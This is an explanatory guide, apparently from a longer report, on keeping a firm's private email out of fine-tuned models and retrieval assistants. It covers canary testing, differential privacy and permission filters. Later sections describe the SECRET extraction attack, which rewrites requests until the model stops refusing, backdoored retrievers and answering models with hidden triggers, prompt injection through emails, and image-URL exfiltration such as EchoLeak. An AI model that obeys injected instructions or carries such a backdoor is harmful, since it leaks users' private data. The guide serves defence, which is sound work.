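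Like unlearning, preference training sets no limit on what a new attack might find, and a thief who has the weights might be able to undo it. The firm would also need to prepare and protect another file of real private passages for this training.

*Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) instead changes how the system chooses each token. The trainer splits the records in half and fine-tunes a separate model on each half. Suppose Priya's number is only in the first half and its next digit is 0. The first model gives 0 a probability of 0.91 and every other digit 0.01, while the second gives each digit 0.1.

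A simple way to combine the two models' predictions is to take the lower of the two probabilities for each digit and rescale the results to add up to 1. This still gives 0 a probability of 0.53, because the first model's high probability for 0 leaves little for the other digits. Segal and colleagues first divide each model's probabilities by their geometric mean, which largely removes this effect and lowers the probability of 0 to 0.15. They also reset most of each tuned model's predictions to those of the original base model, keeping only the ten most influential changes for each token.

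They tested this on invented names paired with ten-digit ID numbers. An attacker recovered 73% of the full numbers from an unprotected model and fewer than 0.1% from the combined system. On three other datasets, the system predicted new text at least as well as the unprotected model. The unprotected model was a weak baseline, because the researchers had trained for 50 passes to force memorisation, which tends to worsen predictions on new text.

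The protection was weaker for ordinary passages. The attacker's accuracy at predicting the next token of mathematical abstracts from the training data fell from 84% to 46%, compared with 38% on abstracts the model had never seen. On stories it fell from 92% to 60%, compared with 45% on unseen stories.

The proof limits how much more likely a token can be under this system than under a similar one that never trained on the record. It holds only if each secret is in just one half of the data and the attacker sees only the combined output. Daniel's mobile number is in the signature of every email he sends, so it would be in both halves unless the firm removed it. A thief who stole the two tuned models could query the first one directly and get the unprotected 0.91. Differential privacy is less vulnerable to both problems, because its guarantee covers stolen weights and weakens gradually as a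 secret is repeated. The combined system also has to run three models for every token.

### Choosing the unit, the budget and the method

The firm should choose the unit of protection first, because the same ε can mean strong protection for an email and none for a person. If it fine-tunes at all, a whole email thread is a sensible unit. A thread keeps a message together with its replies and quotations, and 400,000 emails in threads of ten would still give 40,000 units, far more than the 40 it would have if each employee were a unit. The training program can sample and clip by thread, as Chua and colleagues' program does by person. The firm still has to remove phone numbers and other details that recur across threads before training.

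The firm could start at ε = 1 for each thread, so that an attacker who begins with even odds on whether a thread was in the training data can become at most 73% sure. If the model is too poor to use, the firm can try ε = 3. From about 5 upwards, it should treat the noise as a practical defence that needs testing, and not describe it to employees or clients as a guarantee. Every trial run on the real emails uses up some of the privacy budget, so the firm should find good settings on public email first. It should train a LoRA adapter with the largest batches it can run.

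The result may still be worse than no fine-tuning at all. *DP-SelFT* (Wu, 2026) describes the loss of usefulness from private training as substantial, even with adapters. Starting from VaultGemma would also protect the original training data, but its developers rate its quality as equal to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. If the private model answers no better than an untuned one, the firm should rely on retrieval instead, which already suits its questions better.

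A provider may offer to handle private training for the firm. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that such offers are hard to judge because common standards are lacking, and has published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). At a minimum, the firm should ask for ε, δ, the unit of privacy, and whether the privacy budget includes every run on its data, because "differentially private" without those details could describe anything from strong protection to almost none.

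The firm should still leave out the office manager's email about Daniel, whatever privacy budget it picks. Ines has too few messages and correspondents for differentially private training to work well, so careful selection and early stopping matter more for her.

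## Testing a tuned model before anyone uses it

If the firm fine-tunes a model despite these risks, it should try to extract private text from the model before any employee can. Such a test can look for *memorisation*, which means that the model's weights hold a piece of training text in some form, or for *extraction*, which means that the model reproduces that text in its output. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) explains that extraction requires memorisation, but some memorised text never comes out. A failed extraction therefore doesn't prove that the weights hold no private text.

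### The procedure

1. Write down the release rule before training. It should fix the prompts, the number of attempts, what counts as a recovery and how many recoveries are acceptable. *Are Samples Extracted From Large Language Models Memorized?* warns that arbitrary choices of this kind significantly change the reported rates, so a firm that makes them afterwards may end up choosing a test its model passes.
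2. Invent the canaries. Each could be a short email that ends in a random ten-digit number. The repetition levels should match the cleaned training file. If real phone numbers appear there between one and ten times, the firm could plant 300 canaries at each of one, two, five and ten copies, which adds 5,400 emails. It should add them after removing duplicates, or the software will delete the copies.
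3. Make another 1,000 canaries in the same way and keep them out of training. Noor and colleagues did this, and checked that the two groups had similar lengths and a similar mix of phone numbers and email addresses.
4. Train, and choose the final version by how well it does its job. Noor and colleagues looked at privacy results only after fixing that choice. Otherwise they might have picked a version that happened to do well on their particular canaries.
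5. Give the model the text before each number. Take its greedy answer, then sample many more.
6. Count the recoveries separately for each repetition level, and put the held-back canaries through the same test. If the model "recovers" those too, the numbers are guessable or the test has a fault.

The canaries have to be hard to guess. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) tested a small model trained with differential privacy. Guessing without the model reproduced 32.1% of the canaries whose most likely value had a probability above 1 in 545, but none of the 39 less predictable ones. An address built from someone's name and the firm's domain would be a poor canary, while a random ten-digit number is almost impossible to guess. The firm should also plant some unusual generated emails, since Mitchell and colleagues found that these revealed leakage that older types of canary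 missed.

The canaries don't describe real people, so the firm can release the model it tested. It should not assume the result also applies to a new copy trained without them, because two training runs on the same data can leak differently.

### One phone number, measured four ways

Suppose that after training, the model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.8 at nine positions in a ten-digit number. At the remaining position, it gives the correct digit 0.3 and a wrong digit 0.5.

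Greedy decoding always picks the model's top-ranked token, so if the correct digit in a memorised number ranks lower, a greedy test gets it wrong every time and reports no leak. Chen and Shokri (2026) estimate in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* that greedy methods leave around 90% of partly memorised training data unexplored, because the model ranks the correct token below the top at a few positions.

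*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2025) replaces this yes-or-no result with the chance of success over repeated attempts. One sampled answer contains the whole number with probability p = 0.8⁹ × 0.3, or about 4%. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 34% for ten attempts and 98% for a hundred. If the firm can read the model's token probabilities, it can multiply them to get p without sampling.

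An attacker who can adjust the sampling settings may do better. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) uses token ranks to limit how much better. Whatever the settings, a token ranked second can never have a probability above 1/2, and one ranked third can never have more than 1/3. Here nine digits rank first and one ranks second, so the best possible attack needs about two attempts on average. A real attacker doesn't know the ranks and would need more attempts, but a firm can use the limit to plan for the worst case.

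*Exposure* measures how far the model has narrowed down the possibilities. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) gives the formula, which comes from earlier work by Carlini and colleagues:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

There are 10 billion ten-digit numbers, and log₂ of 10 billion is 33.2. If the probabilities at each position don't depend on the earlier digits, the true number ranks second, behind the version with the wrong digit. Its exposure is 33.2 − log₂ 2 = 32.2 bits, almost the maximum.

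Testers usually compare the secret with a smaller set instead of scoring all 10 billion numbers. If the secret ranks above all 1,000 held-back canaries, its exposure within that set is about 10 bits. But that only places it in roughly the top 0.1%, so as many as 10 million other numbers could still rank above it. An exposure of 10 bits therefore doesn't show whether the number could be extracted. Even a number the model has never seen has an average exposure of about 1.4 bits, because its rank is random.

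### Reading a membership test

The held-back canaries also let the firm run a membership inference test. The firm computes a score for every canary, such as the loss on its digits, and chooses a cut-off. The *false-positive rate* is the share of held-back canaries that the test wrongly flags, and the *true-positive rate* is the share of planted ones that it correctly flags.

If the firm picks a cut-off that flags 10 of the 1,000 held-back canaries and 60 of the 300 that it planted once, the test has a true-positive rate of 20% at a false-positive rate of 1%. How much an attacker learns depends on how many candidates they start with. Among 10,000 emails of which 100 were in the training file, the same test would flag 20 correctly and 99 wrongly. With only 1,000 held-back canaries, the firm can't measure false-positive rates below 0.1%, because each canary is 0.1% of the set.

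The AUC can be low even when some records are seriously exposed. If a tenth of the planted canaries score higher than every held-back one, and the rest have the same distribution of scores as the held-back ones, the AUC is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. That is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, yet an attacker could identify a tenth of the records with near certainty.

A high AUC can also mislead. In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) examined WikiMIA, a public benchmark whose training and non-training texts describe events from different periods. A simple program that used only the words in the texts, without querying a model, reached an AUC of 0.97. The firm can run a similar program on its own canaries. If that program can distinguish planted canaries from held-back ones, the two groups differ in some way unrelated to the model.

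### Averages and exposed individuals

Maricato also showed that an average can hide leaks from individual documents. On a fairer benchmark, asking a model to continue a document gave almost no evidence of whether the document had been in its training data, beyond what could be inferred from the document's words alone. He then took 500 documents from the original training data of Pythia-6.9B, each containing an email address or phone number. He gave the model the text before each address or number and sampled 32 continuations. To exclude details that the model produces in any context, he repeated the test with unrelated openings. For 83 documents, or 16.6%, the model reproduced the exact address or number after the original text but not after the unrelated openings.

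The two experiments used different documents, so they don't show that the same records pass one test and fail the other. But the pattern also appears in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which reports little memorisation on average across 965 training documents, though 51 of them overlapped substantially with the model's output. Many of those 51 were translations or code, where some overlap is unsurprising.

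Maricato's method suits the firm because it lists the affected people as well as giving a rate. If 5,000 phone numbers remain in the training file, 32 attempts at each means 160,000 short answers, which a small model can produce with fairly little computing. However, Maricato's control would discard Daniel's mobile number if the model had learned it from 2,000 signatures and now produced it after any opening. The firm should therefore also run the prompts on the untuned model, and treat any private number that only the tuned model produces as a leak.

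Ines can run the same test on her laptop without planting canaries. Hundreds of them could distort an adapter trained on a few thousand messages, so she should test for the details she least wants revealed, including what she wrote to her friend about the divorce.

When the firm tests longer passages, it should separate private content from standard text. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) found that much of the verbatim text in generated hospital notes was wording shared by many patients. In an email archive, the legal notice at the bottom of every message would similarly inflate the count of verbatim matches.

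### Why the measures disagree

Membership inference depends on how much training changed a text's probability, while extraction depends on the final probability. If training raises the probability of a phone number from one in 10 billion to one in a million, a good membership test may detect the change easily, but an attacker would still need about a million attempts to extract the number. The firm's legal notice could be easy to extract, but it is so common that extracting it would reveal little about whether any particular email was in the file.

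A membership test that identifies training data well may still be poor at predicting which data can be extracted. In a GPT-2 model that Liu and colleagues studied, tuned on Enron email, the test that best identified training emails compared the tuned model with another model, but its scores were the least related to how easily an email could be extracted. Plain loss was a better predictor. Noor and colleagues likewise found that membership and exposure scores were poor guides to which canaries (test strings planted in the training data) they could recover. When Al Sahili and colleagues used membership scores to pick the true continuation from 20 candidates, most scores did about as well as choosing the most probable candidate.

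Che and colleagues built cases in which membership tests and attempts to extract secrets gave very different results. In one, ordinary fine-tuning taught models to reveal secrets after an unrelated cue. The cue recovered at least 98% of the secrets, while the text that should have led to them recovered almost none. For the shortest secrets, the best of the standard membership tests caught between 8% and 23% at a false-positive rate of 5%. A test that needs more computation, because it trains comparison models, caught them all. In another case, the training data hid each secret among 256 equally likely continuations. A membership test identified every secret, but 16 guesses at each recovered only one in 16 of the secrets.

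Someone designed these cases deliberately, so they are weak evidence of how often such leaks happen by accident. They matter most if an outside company supplies the training data or runs the training. Even so, the firm should try several prompt openings for each real detail, because Priya's number may follow different words in different emails.

Liu and colleagues go further, arguing that differential privacy doesn't prevent extraction through an API, the interface through which other software queries a model. Its guarantee is relative, so a probability that was already high can stay high. Che and colleagues show where this objection applies. Leaving aside δ, the chance of extracting a secret in one guess is at most e^ε times the chance of guessing it without the model. For a random ten-digit number in a single protected record, even ε = 8 keeps the chance of extraction below one in 3 million,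 although the same ε guarantees almost nothing against membership inference. With the usual allowance for δ, the limit might be nearer one in 100,000. This protection also weakens with each additional record that contains the number.

Guessable secrets get much less protection. If a model not trained on the office manager's email would output "surgery" 40% of the time, a tighter version of the formula still allows a model trained on it to do so up to 78% of the time at ε = 1. The two papers are compatible because the objection applies mainly to secrets that are easy to guess. The firm should use extraction as its main release test, and membership inference as a warning of leaks that its extraction prompts missed.

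### What zero recoveries prove

Suppose the firm recovers none of the 300 canaries it planted only once. If the true recovery rate were 1%, the chance of recovering none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so the firm can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. With no recoveries from n canaries, the limit is roughly 3/n for reasonably large n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 canaries.

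If 10,000 real phone numbers each appear once in the file and behave like the canaries, the result is still consistent with up to about 100 of them, or one per cent, being recoverable.

The 300 canaries must also be independent and appear the same number of times in the training data. If the firm split them evenly among six repetition counts, it would have only 50 at each, and recovering none of those 50 would still be consistent with a recovery rate of up to 5.8%. Testing 100 canaries in three training runs doesn't give 300 independent results, because a canary that is hard to memorise in one run is probably hard to memorise in the others.

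Finally, the limit applies only to the attack the firm ran. A rate measured with ten attempts is a poor guide to the risk from an employee who can make 10,000, and a worse guide to the risk from a thief who has the weights.

### When a model fails

The firm should not release the model, and should delete its adapter and checkpoints once it has recorded the results. The repetition levels help locate the cause. If only canaries with five or more copies leak, the firm should look for signatures and quoted text that repeat real details that often in the file. If canaries with a single copy leak, it should lower the learning rate, stop training earlier or train with differential privacy.

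It should then retrain from the original base model with new canaries. Making the failed model unlearn the recovered details is unreliable. Che and colleagues applied two unlearning methods until the secrets no longer showed up in a standard check, but they could still recover 81% to 100% of them with the hidden cue.

Repeated testing also weakens the evidence. A model with a true recovery rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of passing the 300-canary test by luck. If the firm trained and tested ten such models, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40%. The firm should record every attempt and use more canaries if it needs several attempts.

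If a model narrowly fails testing, the firm can reduce what users extract by restricting access. It can hide token probabilities, fix the sampling settings and limit the number of queries. In a test by Liu and colleagues, 20% of book passages could be extracted within about 4 billion attempts. Extra training cut that share to 0.4%, and adding limits on the API cut it to 0.03%. Maricato suggests blocking answers that contain any item on a list of known private details. That works for exact phone numbers but misses paraphrases, and the list becomes another sensitive file.

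None of these restrictions constrains someone who has copied the weights. If the model still fails after retraining, the firm should use retrieval instead of fine-tuning.

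## Building retrieval that respects who may see what

With retrieval, the firm doesn't have to guess what a model has memorised, but it must make sure each passage reaches only people who may read it. The safest index holds only shared project and client mail. But suppose the bookkeeper also wants to search payroll mail, and the firm puts both kinds in one index. A site engineer then asks what overtime on the harbour project cost. The closest matches include invoices she may read, but also emails listing what each of her colleagues earned, which she isn't allowed to see.

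### Where a payroll email can go astray

The payroll email can reach the engineer at several steps:

| Step | How the email reaches the wrong reader | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing | The software copies the text without the mailbox's permissions, or copies them once and never updates them | A list of permitted readers stored with every passage and kept current |
| Search | The system compares the question with every passage, whoever is asking | Searching only the passages that the asker may read |
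| Model input | The stored list is out of date, so someone who has left payroll still has access | A second check against current permissions just before the text goes to the model |
| Answer | The system saves the bookkeeper's answer and reuses it when the engineer asks the same question | Reusing saved answers only for the person who first asked |

Some software merges several emails into one passage or summarizes a thread. Only people allowed to read every one of those emails should be able to find the result. If an invoice went to ten people and a reply with wage details went to two of them, only those two should be able to find a summary of both.

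### Checking permissions before the search

The firm can put each employee in one or more groups, such as "projects" and "payroll", and store with each passage a list of the groups that may read it. When the engineer asks her question, the system takes her identity from her sign-in, looks up her groups, and searches only the passages open to at least one of them. The payroll emails never enter the ranking, so the model can't repeat or hint at them.

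*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) measured how permission checks affect search of an assistant's saved memory. Search without permission checks put at least one forbidden item into 82% of 100,000 model inputs. Two designs that checked permissions before ranking put none into 200,000 inputs. With these designs, the share of useful, permitted items that made the top five results was also about 30 percentage points higher than with unrestricted search, probably because forbidden items no longer took up places.

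A system can instead fetch the 20 best matches and then remove the forbidden ones. In the same experiment, this also kept every forbidden item out of the model's input and found just as much permitted material. But each test included only eight distracting items, too few to fill the 20 places. The firm's payroll run produces 40 similar emails a month. If those fill all 20 places for the overtime question, removing them leaves nothing, and the assistant reports that it has no record of the costs even though the invoices are in the index. Filtering before the search avoids this.

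Some systems also follow links from one record to another, for example from an invoice to the emails that discuss it. They need to check the user's permissions at every link, because someone who may see the invoice may not be allowed to see all of those emails. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes one design, Retrieval Pivot, that works this way.

### Why telling the model to keep secrets isn't enough

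If the firm skips the filter, gives the model everything, and instructs it not to discuss wages with anyone outside payroll, the wages are still in the model's input. The instruction makes some answers less likely, but a differently worded question can make them likely again.

He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested four such instructions against SECRET, an attack they built to copy documents out of an index. In 100 questions, the attack recovered 28.6% of the documents without the instructions and between 28.5% and 31.3% with them. The instructions stopped several older and cruder attacks, so they are worth including, but only as a second defence after a filter.

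Using a second model as a gatekeeper doesn't solve the problem either. *ARBITER* (2025) tested a model that decides whether a request fits the asker's role, and it was right 85% of the time on invented roles and documents. At that error rate, if the firm's employees asked 400 questions a day, the model would make about 60 wrong decisions, refusing some legitimate requests and allowing some forbidden ones. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) argues that language models should not decide who ought to receive a document. It proposes a fixed gate that applies rules written by someone accountable for them. The gate doesn't process the wording of the request, so clever wording can't get past it.

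Filtering the finished answer for copied text fails in another way, because a fact such as "Priya earns 52,000" is a leak however the model phrases it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, built a test system that blocked any answer sharing eight consecutive words with a stored document. This stopped long passages from being copied, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous answer, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts.

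*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that permission checks don't stop instructions that an outsider has put in an email the employee is allowed to read.

### Files that were always open to everyone

A filter enforces the permissions the firm has set, which may not be the ones it intended. Suppose that years ago someone saved a salary spreadsheet in a folder that all staff can open, and nobody noticed because nobody had a reason to look there. Once an assistant searches that folder, any employee who asks what a supervisor earns gets the figure, and every permission check passes. This is called *oversharing*.

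People who make custom versions of ChatGPT can upload files for the assistant to draw on, and many seem not to have realised that users could access those files. An investigation called GPTs-Filtor, cited by He and colleagues, found leaks in 618 of 1,331 custom assistants. The leaks exposed 3,645 files, including a bank's internal audit records.

Workplace assistants can also expose files that a firm believes it has deleted. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 demonstration in which Microsoft 365 Copilot revealed content from a confidential document that had supposedly been deleted. This was a researchers' test, not a reported breach, but it shows why deleted files have to be removed from the index as well as the original folder.

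The firm should check for files that are shared too widely before it switches the assistant on. An administrator can list every passage that all 40 employees may read, search the list for words such as "salary", "sick" and "warning", and correct the permissions on the original files. The retrieval system should hide a passage from everyone until someone gives it a permission label.

### Copying an index question by question

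Even when permissions are set correctly, someone with ordinary access can use the assistant to copy records in bulk. They have to make the search return passages they haven't seen yet, and then get the model to reproduce them.

SECRET uses another language model to revise the request until the target stops refusing, which took fewer than 16 attempts on average against one of the models. The attack then sends unrelated snippets of public text until one retrieves a private document. It uses that document to write new queries on related subjects, because similar documents have similar embeddings. When those queries stop finding new documents, it goes back to random text to find a different group of documents.

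He and colleagues tested 16 systems, using four models and two document collections, with and without a secrecy instruction. Each index held 1,000 documents, and each question retrieved ten. The table gives the share of medical conversations recovered nearly word for word from the systems with the instruction.

| Answering model | SECRET, 100 questions | SECRET, 300 questions | Best other attack, 300 questions |
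|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.9% | 34.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.7% | 48.1% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28.8% | 45.7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.7% | 49.4% | 17.8% |

The same attack recovered nothing from models without an index, so the text did not come from their training. These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may refuse more often. But how the attack finds new documents doesn't depend on the model, so the firm shouldn't count on an upgrade to solve the problem.

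If the firm filters before searching, the engineer can extract only emails that she could already open one at a time. Bulk copying is still a risk, since she might do it before leaving for a competitor, but she can't get the payroll that way. The danger is much greater when people may ask questions but may not read the documents behind the answers, as with an assistant for clients. A filter can't help there, because the system has to search those documents on the client's behalf. The firm should give such an assistant an index containing only text it would be willing to send to any client.

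### Separating real records from the model's own words

An answer usually mixes retrieved text with text the model would have written anyway, and this used to give the records some protection. An attacker who read that a patient had joint pain at night couldn't tell whether this detail came from a medical file or was a plausible general remark.

In *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry* (ICLR 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues found a way to identify which sentences in a retrieval system's answer come from its index. They put the same open-ended question to the retrieval system and to an ordinary model, then compared each sentence in the system's answer with the most similar one in the model's. If the ordinary model wrote nothing similar, the sentence probably came from the index. A second program checked whether matching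 sentences agreed, because contradictory sentences such as "this drug is safe" and "this drug is unsafe" can have similar embeddings. A small classifier then made the final decision.

With Llama 3.1 8B, the method picked out 94% of the sentences drawn from medical records, 96% of those from Enron email, and 80% in a collection covering several subjects. These figures cover only sentences that appeared in the answers, and don't measure how much of the index an attacker could obtain. The tests were also small, with 30 questions per collection, most of them used to train the classifier.

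The method makes vague answers less effective at protecting the firm's data. If the assistant mentions in passing that a supervisor will be away for surgery, a curious colleague can ask a public chatbot the same question and infer that the detail probably came from the firm's own data.

### Confirming that a record exists

An attacker can use membership inference to test whether a text is in an index. In one method, according to Tran and colleagues, the attacker removes some words from the text and asks the system to fill them in. If the original is in the index, the search finds it and the model fills the gaps correctly. Common phrases are easy to guess even without the original, so a more recent method compares the result with that of a reference system. In other methods, the attacker asks natural-sounding questions that the system could answer well only with the target document.

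*Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (Yao, Rabbani and Li, 2026) reports that one such attack on unprotected systems had success rates of 28% on Enron email, 84% on ordinary web text and over 99% on European court cases. The rates vary so much that the firm would have to test its own mail to know how vulnerable it is.

Checking permissions before the search also blocks this attack, because a passage that the asker may not read can't influence the answer. A refusal can still reveal that records exist, as in "You don't have access to the three emails about Daniel's sick leave." The assistant should give the same reply whether it found nothing or found only forbidden passages.

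### What the other defences stop, and what they cost

He and colleagues also tested defences that don't depend on who is asking:

| Defence | What SECRET still recovered | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping passages that match the question poorly | 24.6% in 100 questions | About half the relevant documents dropped as well |
| Adding an equal amount of public text | 33.5% in 300 questions, against 44.2% with a fifth as much public text | Effect on ordinary answers not reported |
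| Rephrasing passages before the model reads them | 36.7% in 300 questions, down from 45.5% | Answers beat the originals 37% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss |
| Summarising passages first | No word-for-word copies, but much of the meaning | Answers beat the originals 20% of the time |
| An attack detector | Requests aimed at two of the four models went unnoticed | Flagged 96% of complex but harmless requests |

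The *similarity threshold*, the first defence in the table, can be made stricter, but the answers quickly get much worse. In earlier work cited by Liu, Wang and colleagues, a threshold that reduced copying also cut the overlap between the system's answers and the correct ones from 0.39 to 0.13. They also describe a filter that blocked extraction requests in English but let through 7.5% of them in Arabic and 17.5% in Swahili.

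None of these studies tested a limit on the number of questions, but its effect is easy to estimate. If the index holds 200,000 emails and each question retrieves ten, an employee who can ask 100 questions a day sees at most 1,000 emails a day and needs at least 200 days to copy everything. The limit would affect few people, since few ask that many questions. It gives much less protection to a small, valuable group of records. A year of payroll for 40 people is 480 emails, which a perfectly efficient attacker could collect in 48 questions. SECRET is less efficient than that, but it works by moving from one document to similar ones, and payroll emails resemble one another.

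*Random projection* changes the search by multiplying every embedding, including the question's, by the same secret table of random numbers. In Yao and colleagues' version, this shortens each embedding to 100 numbers. Passages that were close together stay roughly close, but the order of the best matches shifts, so an attacker may not get the passage they were aiming for. On Enron email, the number of leaked addresses, links and phone numbers fell from 217 to 3. The effect on usefulness depended heavily on the model. On questions about court cases, the score for correct answers fell from 97.3 to 95.4 with a 4-billion-weight model, but from 97.2 to 66.7 with a 1-billion-weight one.

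I would treat the drop in leaks with caution.

The system still gives the model the original text of whichever passage it finds, so a question about wages will probably still bring up somebody's wages. The Enron result comes from GPT-2, a very old model, and the method offers no formal guarantee. The method could supplement a permission filter but not replace one.

*Differentially private retrieval* does offer a guarantee. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a system that works like this:

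1. It retrieves 80 documents and has the model answer the question 80 times, using one document each time.
2. It counts how many of the answers contain each word and ranks the words.
3. It looks for a gap in the ranking, such as a 15th word that appears in 30 answers and a 16th that appears in only 12. Changing one document changes one answer, which can narrow the gap by at most two. If the gap is still above two after the system adds random noise, it releases the words above it.
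4. The model answers the question again using only those words. If no gap is wide enough, it gets no help from the index.

A 3-billion-weight model scored 21.7 on one set of 100 general-knowledge questions without any documents, 22.6 with them at ε = 2, and 25.2 at ε = 8. At ε = 1, the system generally did no better than a model with no index. Each question takes about 80 runs of the model, and the privacy guarantee covers only one document and one question. If the same email is among the 80 documents used for each of 100 questions at ε = 2, the simplest accounting adds the ε values to get 200, which provides no meaningful privacy guarantee.

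The method also withholds the kind of detail the firm wants from its index. The name of the supplier who replaced the pumps may appear in only one email, so it would appear in only one of the 80 answers and the method would never release it. The method is better suited to questions that many documents answer in the same way, such as what clients most often complain about.

### Which defences are mature

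Bodea and colleagues scored defences on how much attention they received in the 72 papers and how thoroughly researchers had tested them. The maturity score, from 0 to 1, rises when researchers publish their code, use more than one dataset and discuss the cost of deployment. For protecting an index, access control scored 0.65 for attention but only 0.17 for maturity. Adding harmless text and using similarity thresholds each scored 0.22. Synthetic data scored 0.67, but that score comes from a single paper.

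The low score for access control is a misleading guide for the firm, because it describes research papers on retrieval systems, whereas businesses have used role-based permissions for decades. It is more worrying that only 24% of the papers discussed practical matters such as speed and cost, and that the reviewers found no experiments combining several defences. Their search ended in July 2025, so it misses the newer work on random projection.

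Liu, Wang and colleagues offer some support for putting permissions first. Among the 118 defence papers they examined, attackers who adapted their questions recovered protected information in 38% of the studies that measured copying, but in only 4% of those on blocking access. Few of the studies tried such an attacker, so the 4% figure may be too low.

### Tampered retrievers and answering models

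The embedding model used for search is usually a free download, and someone may have altered it. *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) describes a retriever that works normally until a question contains a hidden trigger, then returns passages that the attacker has planted in the index. This lets the attacker choose what the language model receives, but doesn't by itself reveal private documents.

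Tampering with the answering model can leak retrieved documents even if the retriever has not been compromised. In *RAGLeak* (2026), Chen, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave normally until a question contained a trigger, and then to write out the retrieved documents in a disguised form that the attacker could decode. The attacker needs to publish the model or adapter, wait for someone to install it, and have an account that can ask it questions.

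In tests on corporate email, 58% to 73% of attempts recovered text that closely matched the retrieved documents. On medical conversations, the figure was 91% to 100%. A check for answers that resembled stored documents made no difference, because the text in the answers was disguised. After fine-tuning on clean data, 54% to 100% of attempts still succeeded.

The researchers did not test access controls. But a tampered model can disclose only the passages the search returns, so a permission filter inside the database would limit the attacker to passages their account is already allowed to read. The firm should get its embedding model, answering model and any adapters from their original developers, as it would when choosing a base model for fine-tuning.

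### Setting up the firm's index

The firm should move payroll mail to a second index that only the bookkeeper and the director can search. A mistake in the permissions on project mail then can't expose anyone's wages. When the director asks a question that needs both kinds of mail, the system can search both indexes and show the combined results only to him.

The engineer who asked about overtime has a good reason to know the total but not what each person earned, and no email filter can make that distinction. Payroll software can, if the assistant can query it. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) recommends separate checks on which people or projects, which areas of the business, and which fields the asker may look up, all made outside the model before the query runs. The engineer could then see the harbour project's total but not the names or individual amounts. The checks also have to come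 before the assistant asks her to clarify anything, because a question such as "Do you mean Daniel's overtime or his sick pay?" could itself reveal private information. If only one person on a project worked overtime, the total is that person's overtime pay, so the software should withhold totals for very small groups.

The firm should log every retrieval so that it can trace a leak. *AGL-1* (2026) recommends recording the question, who asked it, which documents and versions the system considered, and why it allowed, refused or redacted them.

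Before launch, the firm can plant a payroll email about an invented employee with an unusual name. A script then asks 50 questions about pay from each of the 38 accounts without payroll access, and searches the 1,900 resulting model inputs for the name. The script should check the inputs and not just the answers, since a model may receive a forbidden passage without mentioning it. A single match means the filter is broken. The firm should repeat the test whenever it changes the index software or its groups. It should also remove people from a group on the day they change jobs.

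Ines doesn't need groups, but if her partner borrows the laptop, a separate user account will keep him out of her index.

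## Stopping hostile content and careless agents from sending data out

A permission filter keeps the site engineer out of payroll mail, but it can't stop the bookkeeper's assistant from sending it to a stranger. The assistant works with her permissions, so every check passes. It may send the data because it follows instructions in an outsider's email (prompt injection), or because it makes a mistake without any attack.

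### Why models follow instructions in emails

When the bookkeeper asks what needs her attention today, the assistant's software joins the developer's instructions, her question, and the emails the search returned into one sequence of tokens. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison blames prompt injection on this joining, because the model can't take account of where each token came from. He compares it to SQL injection, an older attack in which a website treats text typed into a form as a command to its database. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately, but language models have no equivalent separation.

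Developers mark where each part of the input begins and train models to give priority to the developer's and the user's text. But the markers are tokens too, and the priority is a tendency the model learned from examples, not a rule the software enforces. The model may still follow hostile instructions worded unlike anything in those examples.

Better training can't fully solve this problem, because ordinary emails are full of instructions. Either a client or a thief could write, "Please send the revised drawings to our surveyor at this address." Whether the assistant should comply depends on who sent the message and what the bookkeeper wants, and the assistant can't tell either from the wording.

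### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison argues that an attacker can steal data from any system that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

Data can leave in some ways that are easy to miss, without anyone sending an email or attaching a file. If a model's answer contains a web image, the browser requests the image from whatever address the answer gives. An injected instruction can make the model add private text to the end of that address, and whoever runs the server can then read the text in its log. The user may see only a broken picture.

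A mailbox supplies both private data and untrusted content, since anyone can write to it. An assistant that reads the firm's mail already meets two of the conditions, so the firm has to concentrate on stopping it from sending data out. Browser history is similar, because strangers wrote the titles of the pages Ines visited. If she searches her history with a local model that has no internet access, a hostile page title could still distort an answer but could not make the model send her data to the title's author.

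### Four sets of attacks on Copilot

Security researchers have repeatedly found all three conditions in Microsoft's Copilot assistants.

Aim Labs, the research team of a security company, reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025 and published it that June. It was a *zero-click* attack, meaning the victim didn't have to open the attacker's email or follow a link. The email contained passages on several common office subjects, such as taking leave, so that Copilot's search was likely to retrieve it when an employee asked an ordinary question. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions let through the email, which addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an assistant.

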